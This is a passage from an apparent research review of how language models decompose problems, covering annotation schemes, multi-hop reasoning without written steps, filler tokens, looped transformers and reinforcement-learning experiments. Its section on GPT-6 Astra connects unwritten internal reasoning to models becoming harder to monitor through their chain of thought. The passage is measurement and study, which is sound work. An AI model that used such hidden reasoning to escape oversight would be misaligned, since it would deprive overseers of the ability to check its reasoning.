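| How one plan leads to another, or to a check | proceed, verify, decompose, backtrack |
| The attitude of a comment on an earlier step | positive, negative, uncertain |
| Whether two steps agree | support, attack |

Suppose a model begins the pens problem with "First I need all the pens" and continues "so I'll count the small boxes, then the large ones". Both statements are planning nodes, and a "decompose" arrow joins them because the second adds detail to the first. The line with 24 gets an "execute" arrow from the plan. The line with 54 gets "infer" arrows from the lines with 24 and 30.

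In this scheme, "infer" arrows mark sub-problems whose answers the text later uses, as in the dependency graphs described earlier, and "decompose" arrows mark splits stated in the text. A count of steps would mix the two together. A solution that goes straight to 4 × 6 = 24 has "infer" arrows but no "decompose" arrows. It resembles an ordinary chain-of-thought solution, whereas a least-to-most solution also states how it splits the problem.

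Four of the researchers annotated 31 solutions by hand, about 2,100 steps, with two people working separately on each solution. The solutions came from QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, and covered mathematics, physics and chemistry. Agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was 0.89 for the node types and 0.92 for the arrows. One person had divided the texts into nodes beforehand, so these figures do not measure disagreement about where a step begins and ends.

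Two Gemini models annotated 1,260 solutions with about 248,000 steps. The solutions came from five models, three of them reasoning models, on 30 AIME problems, 198 science questions and 24 debating topics. The resulting graphs vary greatly in size. QwQ-32B averaged 456 nodes on AIME, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, averaged 29 on the debating topics. The average number of incoming arrows per node varied much less, from 1.3 to 2.0.

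A pure chain or tree has fewer arrows than nodes, so an average above 1 arrow per node suggests that many steps feed several later ones, as 54 does in the pens problem. But this average is only a rough guide to logical reuse, because it counts arrows for restating, checking and planning as well as for inference.

Lee and colleagues also compared how often each node-arrow-node combination occurs. The graphs grouped more by subject than by model, with more chains of inference in mathematics and more strings of successive plans in the debates. The reasoning models closely resembled one another. On a measure where 0 means identical distributions, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 differed by 0.010, while their non-reasoning counterparts, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3, differed by 0.083. Training for reasoning seems to lead different models to write in a similar style, although the comparison can't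 show which part of the training causes this.

Much of what the reasoning models write contributes nothing to the answer. Among steps that another Gemini model judged wrong, 79.6% had no path to the final answer, mostly because the model abandoned that approach. Another 6.0% led to a correct answer anyway, and only 14.4% led to a wrong one. Many steps in a long text therefore only look like sub-problems, so counting steps overstates how far the solution is split.

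The models also corrected their work along the way. Each text averaged 19.1 checks in the middle of a solution and 6.1 checks of a finished answer. When a check explicitly corrected a step, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%. The annotator was also more likely to draw an arrow to a correct final answer from the corrected version than from the original (20% against 5%). However, Lee and colleagues found that their arrows agree poorly with a causal measure of which steps influence which.

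### Weaknesses of labelling

Several labelling schemes have a category for subgoals, including a widely used list by Gandhi and colleagues, in which setting subgoals is one of four behaviours. A labeller can easily mistake formatting for a subgoal. In an example from *Hierarchical Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), Alice buys four apples at $3 each and two oranges at $5 each. The solution has four numbered steps, which work out $12 for the apples, work out $10 for the oranges, add the two, and state the answer. Someone who counts step markers finds four subgoals, but only the first two steps are sub-problems. A labeller who relies on markers can also miss subgoals, since a model that writes "(24 + 30) × 2/3 = 36" has split the pens problem without any marker.

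Lee and colleagues' two annotators disagreed about whether one sentence was reasoning or planning. The sentence noted that Z is a midpoint and that the midpoint formula would therefore give X. Because "decompose" arrows run only between planning nodes, such labeling choices affect how much explicit splitting a text appears to contain.

Language models can make large errors when they do the labelling. Against the hand-made graphs, the best automatic labeller scored 0.865 out of 1 for nodes but only 0.646 for arrows. The researchers then checked 30 automatic graphs by editing them, and the scores were 0.909 and 0.869. The two tests used different texts, so they are not strictly comparable, but people who start from a finished graph probably leave debatable arrows in place, which would raise the arrow score. The 0.89 for the six-state labels may also be too high, because it too came from reviewing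 labels that GPT-4o-mini had already assigned.

Different schemes can also label the same text differently, even when they share a category name. "Let's calculate the third step again" is backtracking in the six-state scheme, but in ReasoningFlow it would most naturally be a plan with a "verify" arrow, because "backtrack" there means replacing one plan with another. Backtracking rates from the two schemes are therefore not comparable. Other schemes take their categories from theories of human problem-solving. *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (2025), for example, uses Schoenfeld's account of how people work through mathematics problems.

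Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, object to fixed lists of reasoning habits because they focus an analysis on what researchers expect and can miss other habits. Instead, they have a language model compare solutions by two reasoning models, describe the differences in words, and add new features whenever a classifier misidentifies which model wrote a text. Across 24,444 solutions from 12 models, the method distinguished models that differed substantially in size, family or specialism with 80% to 100% accuracy. When the models differed in size, it beat Gandhi and colleagues' list by 11.7% on average. It also found habits missing from that list, such as writing out a molecule's structural formula to inspect its bonds.

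An open list is also biased, because the method selects features that separate one model from another and so can miss a habit that all models share. Splitting problems may well be such a habit. This bias may partly explain why Chen and colleagues, who searched for differences, found reasoning models easy to distinguish, while Lee and colleagues, who compared overall proportions of general categories, found them much alike.

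Lee and colleagues address concerns about reliability by reporting agreement figures and partial manual checks, which are more thorough than most. Shahariar and colleagues acknowledge that a machine without memory is a simplification. Neither response establishes whether the categories are right for measuring decomposition. A graph with "infer" arrows is clearly a better measure of decomposition than a count of states or step markers, though automatic annotation gets the "infer" labels wrong most often.

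### Whether models find a good split on their own

A text can be full of sub-problems and still split the task badly. To judge the quality of a split, it helps to have tasks where researchers know what a good one looks like. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, use three such tasks:

- Majority: decide whether a list of zeros and ones has more ones.
- Triple matching: decide whether two earlier numbers in a list, added to the last one, give a multiple of a fixed number m.
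- Reachability: decide whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links.

They first prove a lower bound on the number of reasoning tokens these tasks need. Their model of a transformer, called a bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO), limits how much information can move while the transformer produces one token. If the input is split at any point, only a short summary of the first part and a few individual tokens from it can reach the second part, and these limits don't grow with the length of the input. With too few reasoning tokens, two inputs with different answers can look identical to the transformer at every step, so it writes the same reasoning and answer for both and gets one of them wrong.

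For all three tasks, the required reasoning grows at least in proportion to the input, however the model splits the problem. (For reachability, input size means the number of links.) Some other tasks also require written steps but need fewer tokens. For example, k tokens are enough to follow k pointers through a list, even if the list is much longer. The proofs apply to real transformers only to the extent that these have the same bottleneck.

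Tomlinson and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 500 examples of each task at each of several sizes, up to 101. With reasoning switched off, accuracy soon fell to chance as the problems grew. With reasoning on, accuracy was nearly perfect at every effort level, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly linearly with problem size. OpenAI's interface reports the number of these tokens but hides their content. The researchers think GPT-5.2 probably counts the ones reliably in its hidden reasoning. That would fit the linear growth, but so would counting in blocks or going over the list twice.

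The researchers turned off GPT-5.2's hidden reasoning and asked it to think step by step in its answer, so that they could read the steps. On the majority task, it often refused to count one item at a time or jumped immediately to a wrong total. Its results with hidden reasoning suggest that it could solve the task, but it did not use this simple split even when the prompt explicitly told it to count the ones.

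On triple matching, the same general instruction often led to a good method. In the list 3, 9, 7, 5, 4 with m = 10, the last number is 4, so 9 needs a partner ending in 7. The list has one, and 9 + 7 + 4 = 20. Working out each number's required partner replaces the search for pairs with a series of simple lookups. Tomlinson and colleagues use the same split to prove that a number of tokens proportional to the list's length is enough. On reachability, GPT-5.2 likewise searched the network link by link.

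Models can therefore find a good split without being told which one to use, but they don't do so reliably. The researchers suggest that this is partly because some problems seem to allow a shortcut. A total looks like something one can state at once, unlike the answer to a triple-matching problem. The readable texts came from a prompt that asked for steps, so they are only indirect evidence of what GPT-5.2 does in its hidden reasoning.

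### Whether supplying a split helps

Huang and colleagues tested a prompt, Hi-CoT, that makes a model alternate between saying what to do next and doing it. The prompt fixes the form of the solution and leaves the sub-problems to the model. They compared it with other prompts on 13 open models and five mathematics benchmarks. On average, accuracy was 6.2 percentage points higher than with an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, and the texts were 13.9% shorter. These are average accuracies over the five benchmarks for four of the models:

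| Model | Chain of thought | Plan first, then solve | Hi-CoT, relaxed format | Hi-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 19.7% | 23.6% | 30.4% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.0% | 29.5% | 34.8% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.3% | 36.4% | 39.4% | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 40.2% | 43.4% | 46.2% | 46.2% |

Planning one step at a time helped much more than writing a complete plan at the start. Huang and colleagues argue that this is because a fixed plan cannot adapt to intermediate results, while a new instruction before each step makes the model condense what it has so far. Most of the gain in these rows remained when the prompt no longer required the strict format.

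The baseline scores are suspiciously low, though. With a chain-of-thought prompt, Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved none of the 2024 AIME problems in this study. Shahariar and colleagues, who allowed up to 32,768 tokens per answer, measured 83.3% for a model of that name on the 2025 problems. A tight limit on output length could explain the gap by cutting solutions off before the answer. If so, a prompt that shortens the text would raise accuracy by letting more solutions finish, and the gains would be weak evidence that splitting itself helps.

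Huang and colleagues also report 100% accuracy on two benchmarks among answers that followed the format exactly, and conclude that models have unused reasoning ability. But that figure excludes answers that broke the format, and models may follow the format more easily on easy problems.

*Recursive Language Models*, by Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), goes further and gives a model the tools to hand sub-problems to other models. The system stores a long input in a programming environment. The main model sees only a brief description of it and writes code that inspects parts of the input, passes pieces to further model calls and combines the results. With GPT-5 as the main model, the scores out of 100 depended on how many levels of such calls the system allowed:

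| Task | GPT-5 alone | No sub-calls | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a code base | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| Combining facts from nearly every entry | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| Combining facts from nearly every pair of entries | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |

The jump from the first column to the second partly reflects where the input is stored, since some of the code questions were too long for GPT-5 to read directly. The later columns are a better test of delegation. Delegation helped most on the task with pairs, where the number of small judgements grows with the square of the input's size, and helped less consistently on the code questions. With Qwen3-Coder-480B as the main model, allowing sub-calls lowered the score on the code questions from 66.0 to 56.0 and raised it on the second task from 43.5 to 48.0.

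How well a model uses such a system also depends on its training. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, did poorly with the same tools. Zhang and colleagues then trained it on 1,000 examples of a larger model using the tools on material unrelated to the test tasks, and its performance improved by a median of 28.3%.

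## Tests in which models must answer without writing steps

Transcripts show how a model splits a problem in writing. To test whether it can also do so internally, researchers ask a question that chains several facts or operations and require an immediate answer. If the answer is right, and the model could not have memorized it or reached it by a shortcut, the network must have combined the facts internally. This method works even on commercial models whose activations outsiders cannot see.

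Each lookup or operation in the chain is a hop, and the intermediate answer that links one hop to the next is a bridge entity. Researchers call the condition in which models must answer without writing steps no-CoT, for "no chain of thought".

### The compositionality gap

What is the calling code of the country where Frida Kahlo was born? The first hop leads to Mexico, the bridge entity, and the second to +52. Press, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, asked versions of GPT-3 thousands of such questions, and also asked the two simple questions behind each one. The compositionality gap is the share of failures among the chained questions for which the model knows both facts:

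gap = (both facts right, chained question wrong) ÷ (both facts right).

The compositionality gap measures how often a model answers a two-step question incorrectly despite answering both of its component questions correctly. For GPT-3 the gap was roughly 40%, and it did not shrink with model size. Larger versions recalled more facts but were no better at combining the facts they recalled.

The formula counts the other 60% as successful composition, which is an overestimate. For example, the bridge entity in "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" is John Lennon, but Yoko Ono's name appears near the song's title in many texts, so a model can answer correctly without identifying Lennon. Guessing also inflates the score when a few answers are much more common than the rest.

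Sohee Yang, Nora Kassner and colleagues (2024) tried to remove such cases in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* They dropped questions whose starting entity and answer occur together in large text collections, which they used as a substitute for the models' unpublished training data. Success on the remaining questions depended heavily on the type of bridge. When the models knew both facts, the best of them correctly answered about 80% of the chained questions if the bridge was a country and about 5% if it was a year. An overall average therefore depends heavily on the dataset's mix of questions.

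Invented facts are safer than filtered natural ones because no existing text joins the two ends of the chain, whereas a filter can miss a document that does. In *Lessons from studying two-hop latent reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught made-up facts to models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o by fine-tuning (further training on a small set of texts). When both facts were invented and came from separate documents, the models could combine them in writing but scored at chance when they had to answer without writing steps. They did better when the two facts shared a training document or appeared together in the prompt. They could also combine an invented fact with a natural one, such as a fictional person's birthplace with something they already knew about that city.

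The mixed case shows that two-hop reasoning without written steps is possible. The failure with two invented facts is harder to interpret, because natural facts appear in many contexts during pretraining, while brief fine-tuning may store a fact in a way that lets the model recall it but not reason with it. Balesni and colleagues warn that an artificial set-up can cause failures and that shortcuts can cause successes.

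### Scores on natural facts

A question set from January 2026 returns to natural facts but chains largely unrelated ones. For example, one question is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Most question patterns allow many answers, so always guessing the most likely one should score below 5%. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions correctly, and its three-hop score is no better than guessing. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 60% and 34%. No model did clearly better than chance on four-hop questions.

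The higher scores depend partly on filler tokens, which are extra tokens without content. Here the prompt included a count from 1 to 300 after the question:

| Model | Hops | No filler | Filler to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 46% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 17% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 3 | 5% | 7% |

The model also runs its layers at each filler position, so it has more places to look up facts, and later positions can use what earlier ones computed. But the filler is fixed in advance and cannot carry a result from the top layers back to the bottom, as a written "54" does. Filler therefore makes room for more parallel work but adds hardly any depth. Repeating the question several times helped about as much. Wei and colleagues tried rows of dots as a control in 2022 and found that they made no difference, so newer models seem to have learned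 to use empty tokens.

Much of the difficulty is in recalling the facts. When the prompt supplied a table of possible facts for every hop and repeated the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered all two-hop and three-hop questions and more than 75% of four-hop questions. Without the tables, it did worse than the older Opus 4. Models also did better at adding up several unrelated facts than at following a chain with the same number of facts, as one would expect if they can look up separate facts in parallel.

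Gemini 3 Pro's scores are less certain because its reasoning cannot be switched off. To work around this, the test supplied the opening of the reply and marked any response that included reasoning as wrong, which may have lowered the scores. There is also a small chance that the model reasoned without the interface reporting it, which would have raised them.

Results on a single question can also be misleading. When asked for the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube, Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly 80% of the time with filler and 20% without. On a larger set of similar questions, its accuracy was only 36%, even with filler.

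### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and it scored far higher than earlier models when answering without a chain of thought (no-CoT). *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) includes a task of 1,000 questions in which the model follows a chain of up to ten lookups. Astra answered all of them correctly, while GPT-5.5 got 63%.

Chains of facts from memory remained harder. In another test that month, a researcher made up 24 prompts, mostly multi-hop questions, and gave them to Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model answered each prompt at least 20 times, for 540 runs per model, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens in any of them. One group of questions shows how accuracy changed as the chain got longer. All four ask for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor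 is the one who gave a certain city's international airport its name. They differ in how they identify the city:

| The city in the question | Astra | Sol | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% | 20 |

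Including the step about letters, the first question has three hops and the last has six. The questions were new, so Astra is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. But a model could skip the river and the capital by guessing the inventor, since few international airports are named after inventors. This shortcut works equally well for all four questions, so the falling scores suggest that Astra did not always use it, though longer wording might also make a guess less reliable.

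The number of runs makes the results look more precise than they are. Fifty runs of one question measure Astra's accuracy on that question quite well, but 24 prompts chosen by one person are weak evidence about multi-hop questions in general. The 20% in the last row represents four correct answers.

Filler tokens helped Astra on some tasks. On 897 competition mathematics problems, its accuracy was 77.1% without filler and about 12 percentage points higher with a count to 500 as filler. The gain on graduate-level science questions was under 4 points, and on a set of numerical strategy questions a count to 10 lowered the score by 14 points.

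### Measuring unwritten reasoning in human time

Hops are an awkward unit for tasks such as mathematics or code, so some researchers measure no-CoT ability as a time horizon. A model's time horizon is the time humans need for tasks that the model completes half the time. To estimate it, researchers fit a falling curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths and find where it crosses 50%. For GPT-5.5 the estimate was 3 minutes, with a 95% interval from under 1 minute to about an hour.

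For Astra, the curve had too little to go on. The suite has 37 benchmarks, 31 of them with short answers, and Astra scored at least 98% on ten. Without enough long tasks that the model fails, the fit can put the crossing point almost anywhere:

| How the estimate treats the short-answer tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Real results only | 2.5 hours |
| Real results plus ten imaginary long benchmarks, all scored 0% | 19 minutes |
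| Benchmarks with nearly uniform scores removed | 9 minutes |

The imaginary benchmarks represent tasks of 2 to 96 hours. A score of zero is plausible for 96-hour tasks, but the data don't show that Astra would fail every two-hour task. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a probable range of 15 to 40 minutes, which is more a judgement than a measurement. Astra's horizon also varies widely between tasks. It is about 15 seconds on KenKen, a number puzzle, and over two hours on spotting sabotage from an agent's actions.

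Even so, Astra clearly improved on its predecessors. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had forecast that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published newer results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* in December 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models in AISI's tests had reached about 6 minutes.

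A person may spend most of the 40 minutes on calculations that a network can do in parallel, or on finding a method that the model recognizes at once, so neither figure means that Astra carries out 40 minutes of consecutive reasoning in one pass. The airport questions also suggest that it doesn't, because Astra usually gets the longest one wrong, though someone who knows the facts could answer it in a minute or two.

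### Looped transformers

One proposed explanation for Astra's results is that it is a looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, which sends activations through some or all of its layers more than once before it produces a token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language-model design, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that runs its 22 layers twice. Each token passes through 44 layers of computation, but the model stores weights for only 22. Ouro-Thinking 2.6B, from ByteDance, runs 48 layers four times.

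Looping could help especially with chained facts. A transformer stores much of its knowledge in the weights of particular layers. If the bridge entity appears only after the layers that hold the second fact, an ordinary model cannot go back to look that fact up. A looped model can carry the bridge entity back to those layers in its activations on the next pass, without writing any text. Raschka describes experiments from 2025 in which looping barely changed the number of facts a model could memorize but improved performance on multi-step mathematics. In a separate model with a variable number of loops, scores on a commonsense completion test levelled off after about eight loops, while scores on GSM8K word problems continued to rise.

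Whether Astra uses looping is uncertain. The news outlet The Information reported shortly before the release that it does. Raschka considers this highly likely but noted in September that OpenAI had not confirmed it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of Astra's computation graph is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This is consistent with a few loops over a shorter stack, but also with an ordinary model that has up to twice as many layers as GPT-4. The bound also limits how much Astra's opaque serial depth can have grown.

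OpenAI itself puts more weight on pretraining. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) linked the models' improvement without verbalized reasoning to better pretraining and did not mention looping. Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) linked better no-CoT reasoning to lower perplexity, meaning better prediction of text, and to some changes in architecture.

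Scores rose a long way between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro, before the reports about Astra, so looping is not needed to explain every gain. But "better pretraining" does not explain how a network fits more dependent lookups into one pass. Separating the two explanations would require training models with and without loops on the same data, with the same amount of computation, and comparing them on multi-hop questions. Until then, the link between looping and Astra's scores is a reasonable hypothesis with a plausible mechanism.

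### Learning a hidden strategy from answers alone

High scores on natural questions don't show how a model acquired the ability, since it may have learned multi-hop recall from a mix of easy and hard cases in its training data. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) uses a stricter test of whether a model can discover a multi-step strategy when every training problem requires the full strategy and training supplies only the final answer.

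Their task uses a star graph, in which several branches of equal length run out from a central source. With two branches, the links might be

S–A, A–B, B–C and S–D, D–E, E–F.

The model is given the links and a target at the end of one branch, say F, and must name the first point on the way from S to F. Looking only at S doesn't help, because A and D are equally good candidates. The model can work backwards from F to E and then to D. Xu and colleagues call this depth 3 because the target is three links from the source, although working backwards takes two lookups. They left out depth 2, where the answer is the target's neighbour.

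They trained each model on a single depth, starting afresh for the next one. A model passed a depth if it did detectably better than guessing for at least one number of branches, so a pass can mean a small advantage. The greatest depths were:

| Model | How it learned the task | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
| Small eight-layer transformer | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
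| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Examples in the prompt | 7 |

GPT-5.4 reached depth 5 without examples, but this figure is not strictly comparable because OpenAI did not allow fine-tuning of the model. Scale helped much more with the number of branches than with their length. The small transformer failed on graphs with ten branches even at depth 3. Qwen2.5-7B solved those graphs perfectly but failed at depth 4. Giving the small transformer more layers or attention heads did not raise its limit.

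The models could carry out deeper searches than they could discover by training on those depths directly. Language models that Xu and colleagues trained only on graphs of depth 6, 7 or 8 never did better than guessing, yet models trained on shallower graphs beat chance on graphs as deep as 8. Models taught to write out the backward search solved depth 20 after only 20 training updates. The difficulty evidently lies in finding the strategy, much as in the parity task.

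Models do better when their training includes easier examples. Xu and colleagues cite work by Saparov and colleagues (2025), who trained models on a mix of shallow and deep search problems and got nearly perfect results for at least 15 steps, even from small transformers. Ran-Milo and colleagues found a similar benefit when models write out their reasoning.

Xu and colleagues think it unlikely that the limit will suddenly disappear in the strongest models, but they tested nothing newer than GPT-5.4. Astra's ten-hop lookups cast doubt on that forecast but do not refute it, because the task is different and OpenAI's training data may well contain chains of every length. If models mostly learn hidden chains by extending shorter ones, the star-graph limit reflects an unusually harsh training method more than what a large model can do in a single pass.

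### What a correct answer leaves open

When shortcuts are excluded, accuracy shows that a network can combine the facts, but not which intermediate steps it used. Astra may have followed its ten lookups one at a time or combined them in pairs. In the airport questions, it may have found Belgrade before finding the inventor, or it may never have represented Belgrade.

When Xu and colleagues gave the trained Qwen2.5-7B deeper graphs than it had seen in training, 95% of its errors were points on the correct branch but too far along it. In the example above, this would mean answering E instead of D. A model that guessed among the source's neighbours would answer A or D, so these errors suggest a backward search that stopped too early. The small transformer's attention also fits a backward search on graphs with three or more branches. When it answered correctly, its attention concentrated on the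 links between the target and the source. On graphs with only two branches, it solved the task without concentrating on those links. Xu and colleagues suspect that it tried one branch and chose the other by elimination.

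## Training experiments on where step-splitting comes from

Language models may learn to split problems into parts during pretraining, from the many worked mathematics solutions written by people who do this. Or they may learn it during reinforcement learning, because solutions that split a problem succeed more often. Both may contribute, if the base model already splits problems some of the time and reinforcement learning strengthens the useful ways of doing so and extends them to harder problems.

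If models copy step-splitting from their training text, it should appear before any training with rewards, and changing the text should change it. If reward creates step-splitting, it should also appear in models that lacked it. If reward selects among habits a model already has, two models trained with the same rewards should end up with different habits when they start with different ones. Ran-Milo and colleagues' proof that outcome rewards can produce step-by-step reasoning fits selection best, because their network occasionally takes the useful step from the start of training.

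### The same rewards for two different models

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with identical reinforcement learning. The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers using the four arithmetic operations to reach a target. For example, the player can use 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The models received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a bonus of 0.1 for the correct format, so the reward did not directly favour any way of reasoning.

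Both models started with low scores. After about 30 of the 250 training steps, Qwen began to write much longer answers and its accuracy climbed, eventually to about 60%. Llama reached only about 30%. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini count four behaviours in the models' texts:

- Verification: checking a result, for instance by noting that 8 × 35 is 280 and therefore too high
- Backtracking: giving up an approach that isn't working
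- Subgoal setting: naming an intermediate step to aim for
- Backward chaining: working back from the target, for instance by noting that 32 is 8 × 4, so the other three numbers have to make 8

Subgoal setting and backward chaining overlap, because working back from 32 to 8 also sets 8 as a subgoal. The subgoal count includes only subgoals explicitly stated in the output, so it misses the split in a solution that contains only the steps 30 − 25 = 5, 5 + 3 = 8 and 8 × 4 = 32.

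Before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four behaviours more often than either the small Llama model or Llama-3.1-70B. The larger Llama model showed them more often than the small one but still rarely backtracked. During training, Qwen's improvement coincided with a rise in verification and backtracking in particular, while the small Llama model rarely showed any of the four. Late in training, Qwen often stopped commenting on its attempts and tried one calculation after another until it hit the target, so it was still checking results but no longer in words that a labeller would easily notice.

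### Supplying the habits before the reward

Qwen and Llama differ in many ways, so the comparison alone cannot show that these behaviours caused the improvement. Gandhi and colleagues therefore "primed" the models by fine-tuning them on 1,000 Countdown solutions before reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the solutions under instructions to use certain behaviours and avoid the others. After priming with all four behaviours, Llama did as well as Qwen or better.

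One control removed the reasoning, and another replaced it with placeholder text of the same length. Llama stayed at about 30% to 35% in both, so longer answers alone did not help. Example solutions that showed the four behaviours but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones. The examples evidently helped by giving Llama a way of searching, which reward could then improve.

When models primed with all four habits were trained with reward, backtracking and verification became more common, while subgoal setting and backward chaining declined. Subgoal setting persisted when the priming examples combined it only with backtracking. The researchers conclude that backtracking and verification mattered most in Countdown, and they expect other tasks to favour other behaviours.

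Countdown is a poor test of subgoal setting. The problems had three or four starting numbers, so a solution needs at most three operations, and a model can do well by trying combinations. All five sets of priming examples with real reasoning included backtracking, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of subgoal setting.

Gandhi and colleagues then changed Llama's pretraining data. They first examined 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web text, OpenWebMath and FineMath, and found that backtracking and verification were infrequent. Next they used Qwen-2.5-32B to find OpenWebMath documents with and without the four behaviours and rewrite each one as a question, a train of thought and an answer, which produced two sets of 8.3 million tokens each. When Llama was later trained with rewards, it improved about as much as Qwen if it had been further pretrained on the set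 rich in these behaviours, but only a little if it had been further pretrained on the other set.

This is strong evidence that earlier text affects what reward can achieve, but weaker evidence that models copy their habits from people. A language model rewrote the documents, and for the enriched set it was asked to include the target behaviours. Llama may therefore have learned partly from Qwen's way of reasoning, and the experiment does not show how Qwen acquired it.

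### Planning phrases and two phases of learning

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, argue that reward makes models rediscover a hierarchy already present in human solutions, with planning above calculation. Testing this required an automatic way to tell the two apart, so they collected short phrases from successful solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions. They count every token inside these phrases, which they call strategic grams, as a planning token and every other token as an execution token.

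The researchers then followed eight models, some of which also accept images, through reinforcement learning. In a typical run, the models first became much more certain of their execution tokens, which Wang and colleagues interpret as learning to calculate reliably. After that, the variety of planning phrases rose, along with accuracy and the length of solutions. They measured variety as the entropy of the phrase frequencies,

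H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of each phrase. If a model used only two phrases, 90% and 10% of the time, H would be 0.47 bits. With equal use it would be 1 bit.

Not every model showed both phases. Stronger models such as Qwen3-4B-Instruct went through the first one briefly or not at all. Llama-3.1-8B became more certain of its calculations, but its planning did not become more varied, and its accuracy stagnated and later declined. Longer solutions also have room for more kinds of phrases, so the fact that length, variety and accuracy rose together does not show that better planning caused the improvement. An analysis of wrong solutions, in which GPT-4o judged the main cause of each failure, supports that claim more directly. Strategy errors fell more during training than other errors did.

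If planning is the bottleneck, giving it more of the credit for a success should speed up learning. The usual method, GRPO, has the model write several solutions to each problem and gives every token in a solution the credit

A = (reward of this solution) − (average reward of the group).

Wang and colleagues' variant, HICRA, adds 0.2 × |A| to the credit of planning tokens. If half the solutions in a group are correct, tokens in a correct one get +0.5 and tokens in a wrong one −0.5. Under HICRA, planning tokens get +0.6 and −0.4 instead. These are some of the results, in percent:

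| Model | Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | GRPO | 68.5 | 60.0 | 96.2 |
| | HICRA | 73.1 | 65.1 | 97.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | GRPO | 24.9 | 23.8 | 83.0 |
| | HICRA | 31.0 | 27.6 | 89.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GRPO | 8.9 | 0.5 | 53.0 |
| | HICRA | 8.3 | 0.8 | 54.8 |

The Qwen models gained on most benchmarks, while Llama's results were mixed. Wang and colleagues suggest that extra planning does not help a model that can't carry out its plans reliably. For Qwen2.5-7B, HICRA and an older method, Open-Reasoner-Zero, have the same scores to the decimal on four of the six benchmarks, which may be a copying error.

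The main objection, which the researchers acknowledge, is that a list of phrases is only a proxy for planning. The published list includes "but", "so", "now" and "since", so the first word of their own example of a calculation step, "so we add 5 to both sides", would count as planning. "Rearrange the equation" is also on the list. Removing a random 30% of the phrases left the curves for variety almost unchanged, which shows that the result doesn't depend on a few entries but not that the entries measure planning.

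HICRA also favours the listed phrases whether or not they help. In the example above, the credit for planning tokens averages +0.1 across correct and wrong solutions, and the credit for other tokens averages zero. This bonus could account for some of the extra variety. A good control would give the same bonus to equally common phrases that have nothing to do with planning, but the paper compares HICRA only with other training methods, including one that encourages variety in all tokens.

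The list is an even less direct measure of decomposition. It contains "break down the problem" and "let's outline the steps", but most entries mark deductions, doubts or changes of approach, so a model could use more of these phrases without dividing problems any differently.

### Reward as a choice between known methods

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) describes a more controlled experiment, in which the researchers chose which ways of splitting a problem the model knew before reward-based training began. The problems used arithmetic with the numbers 0 to 10, where results wrap around after 10. The researchers replaced the numbers with scrambled symbols to limit how much ordinary mathematical training could help the model.

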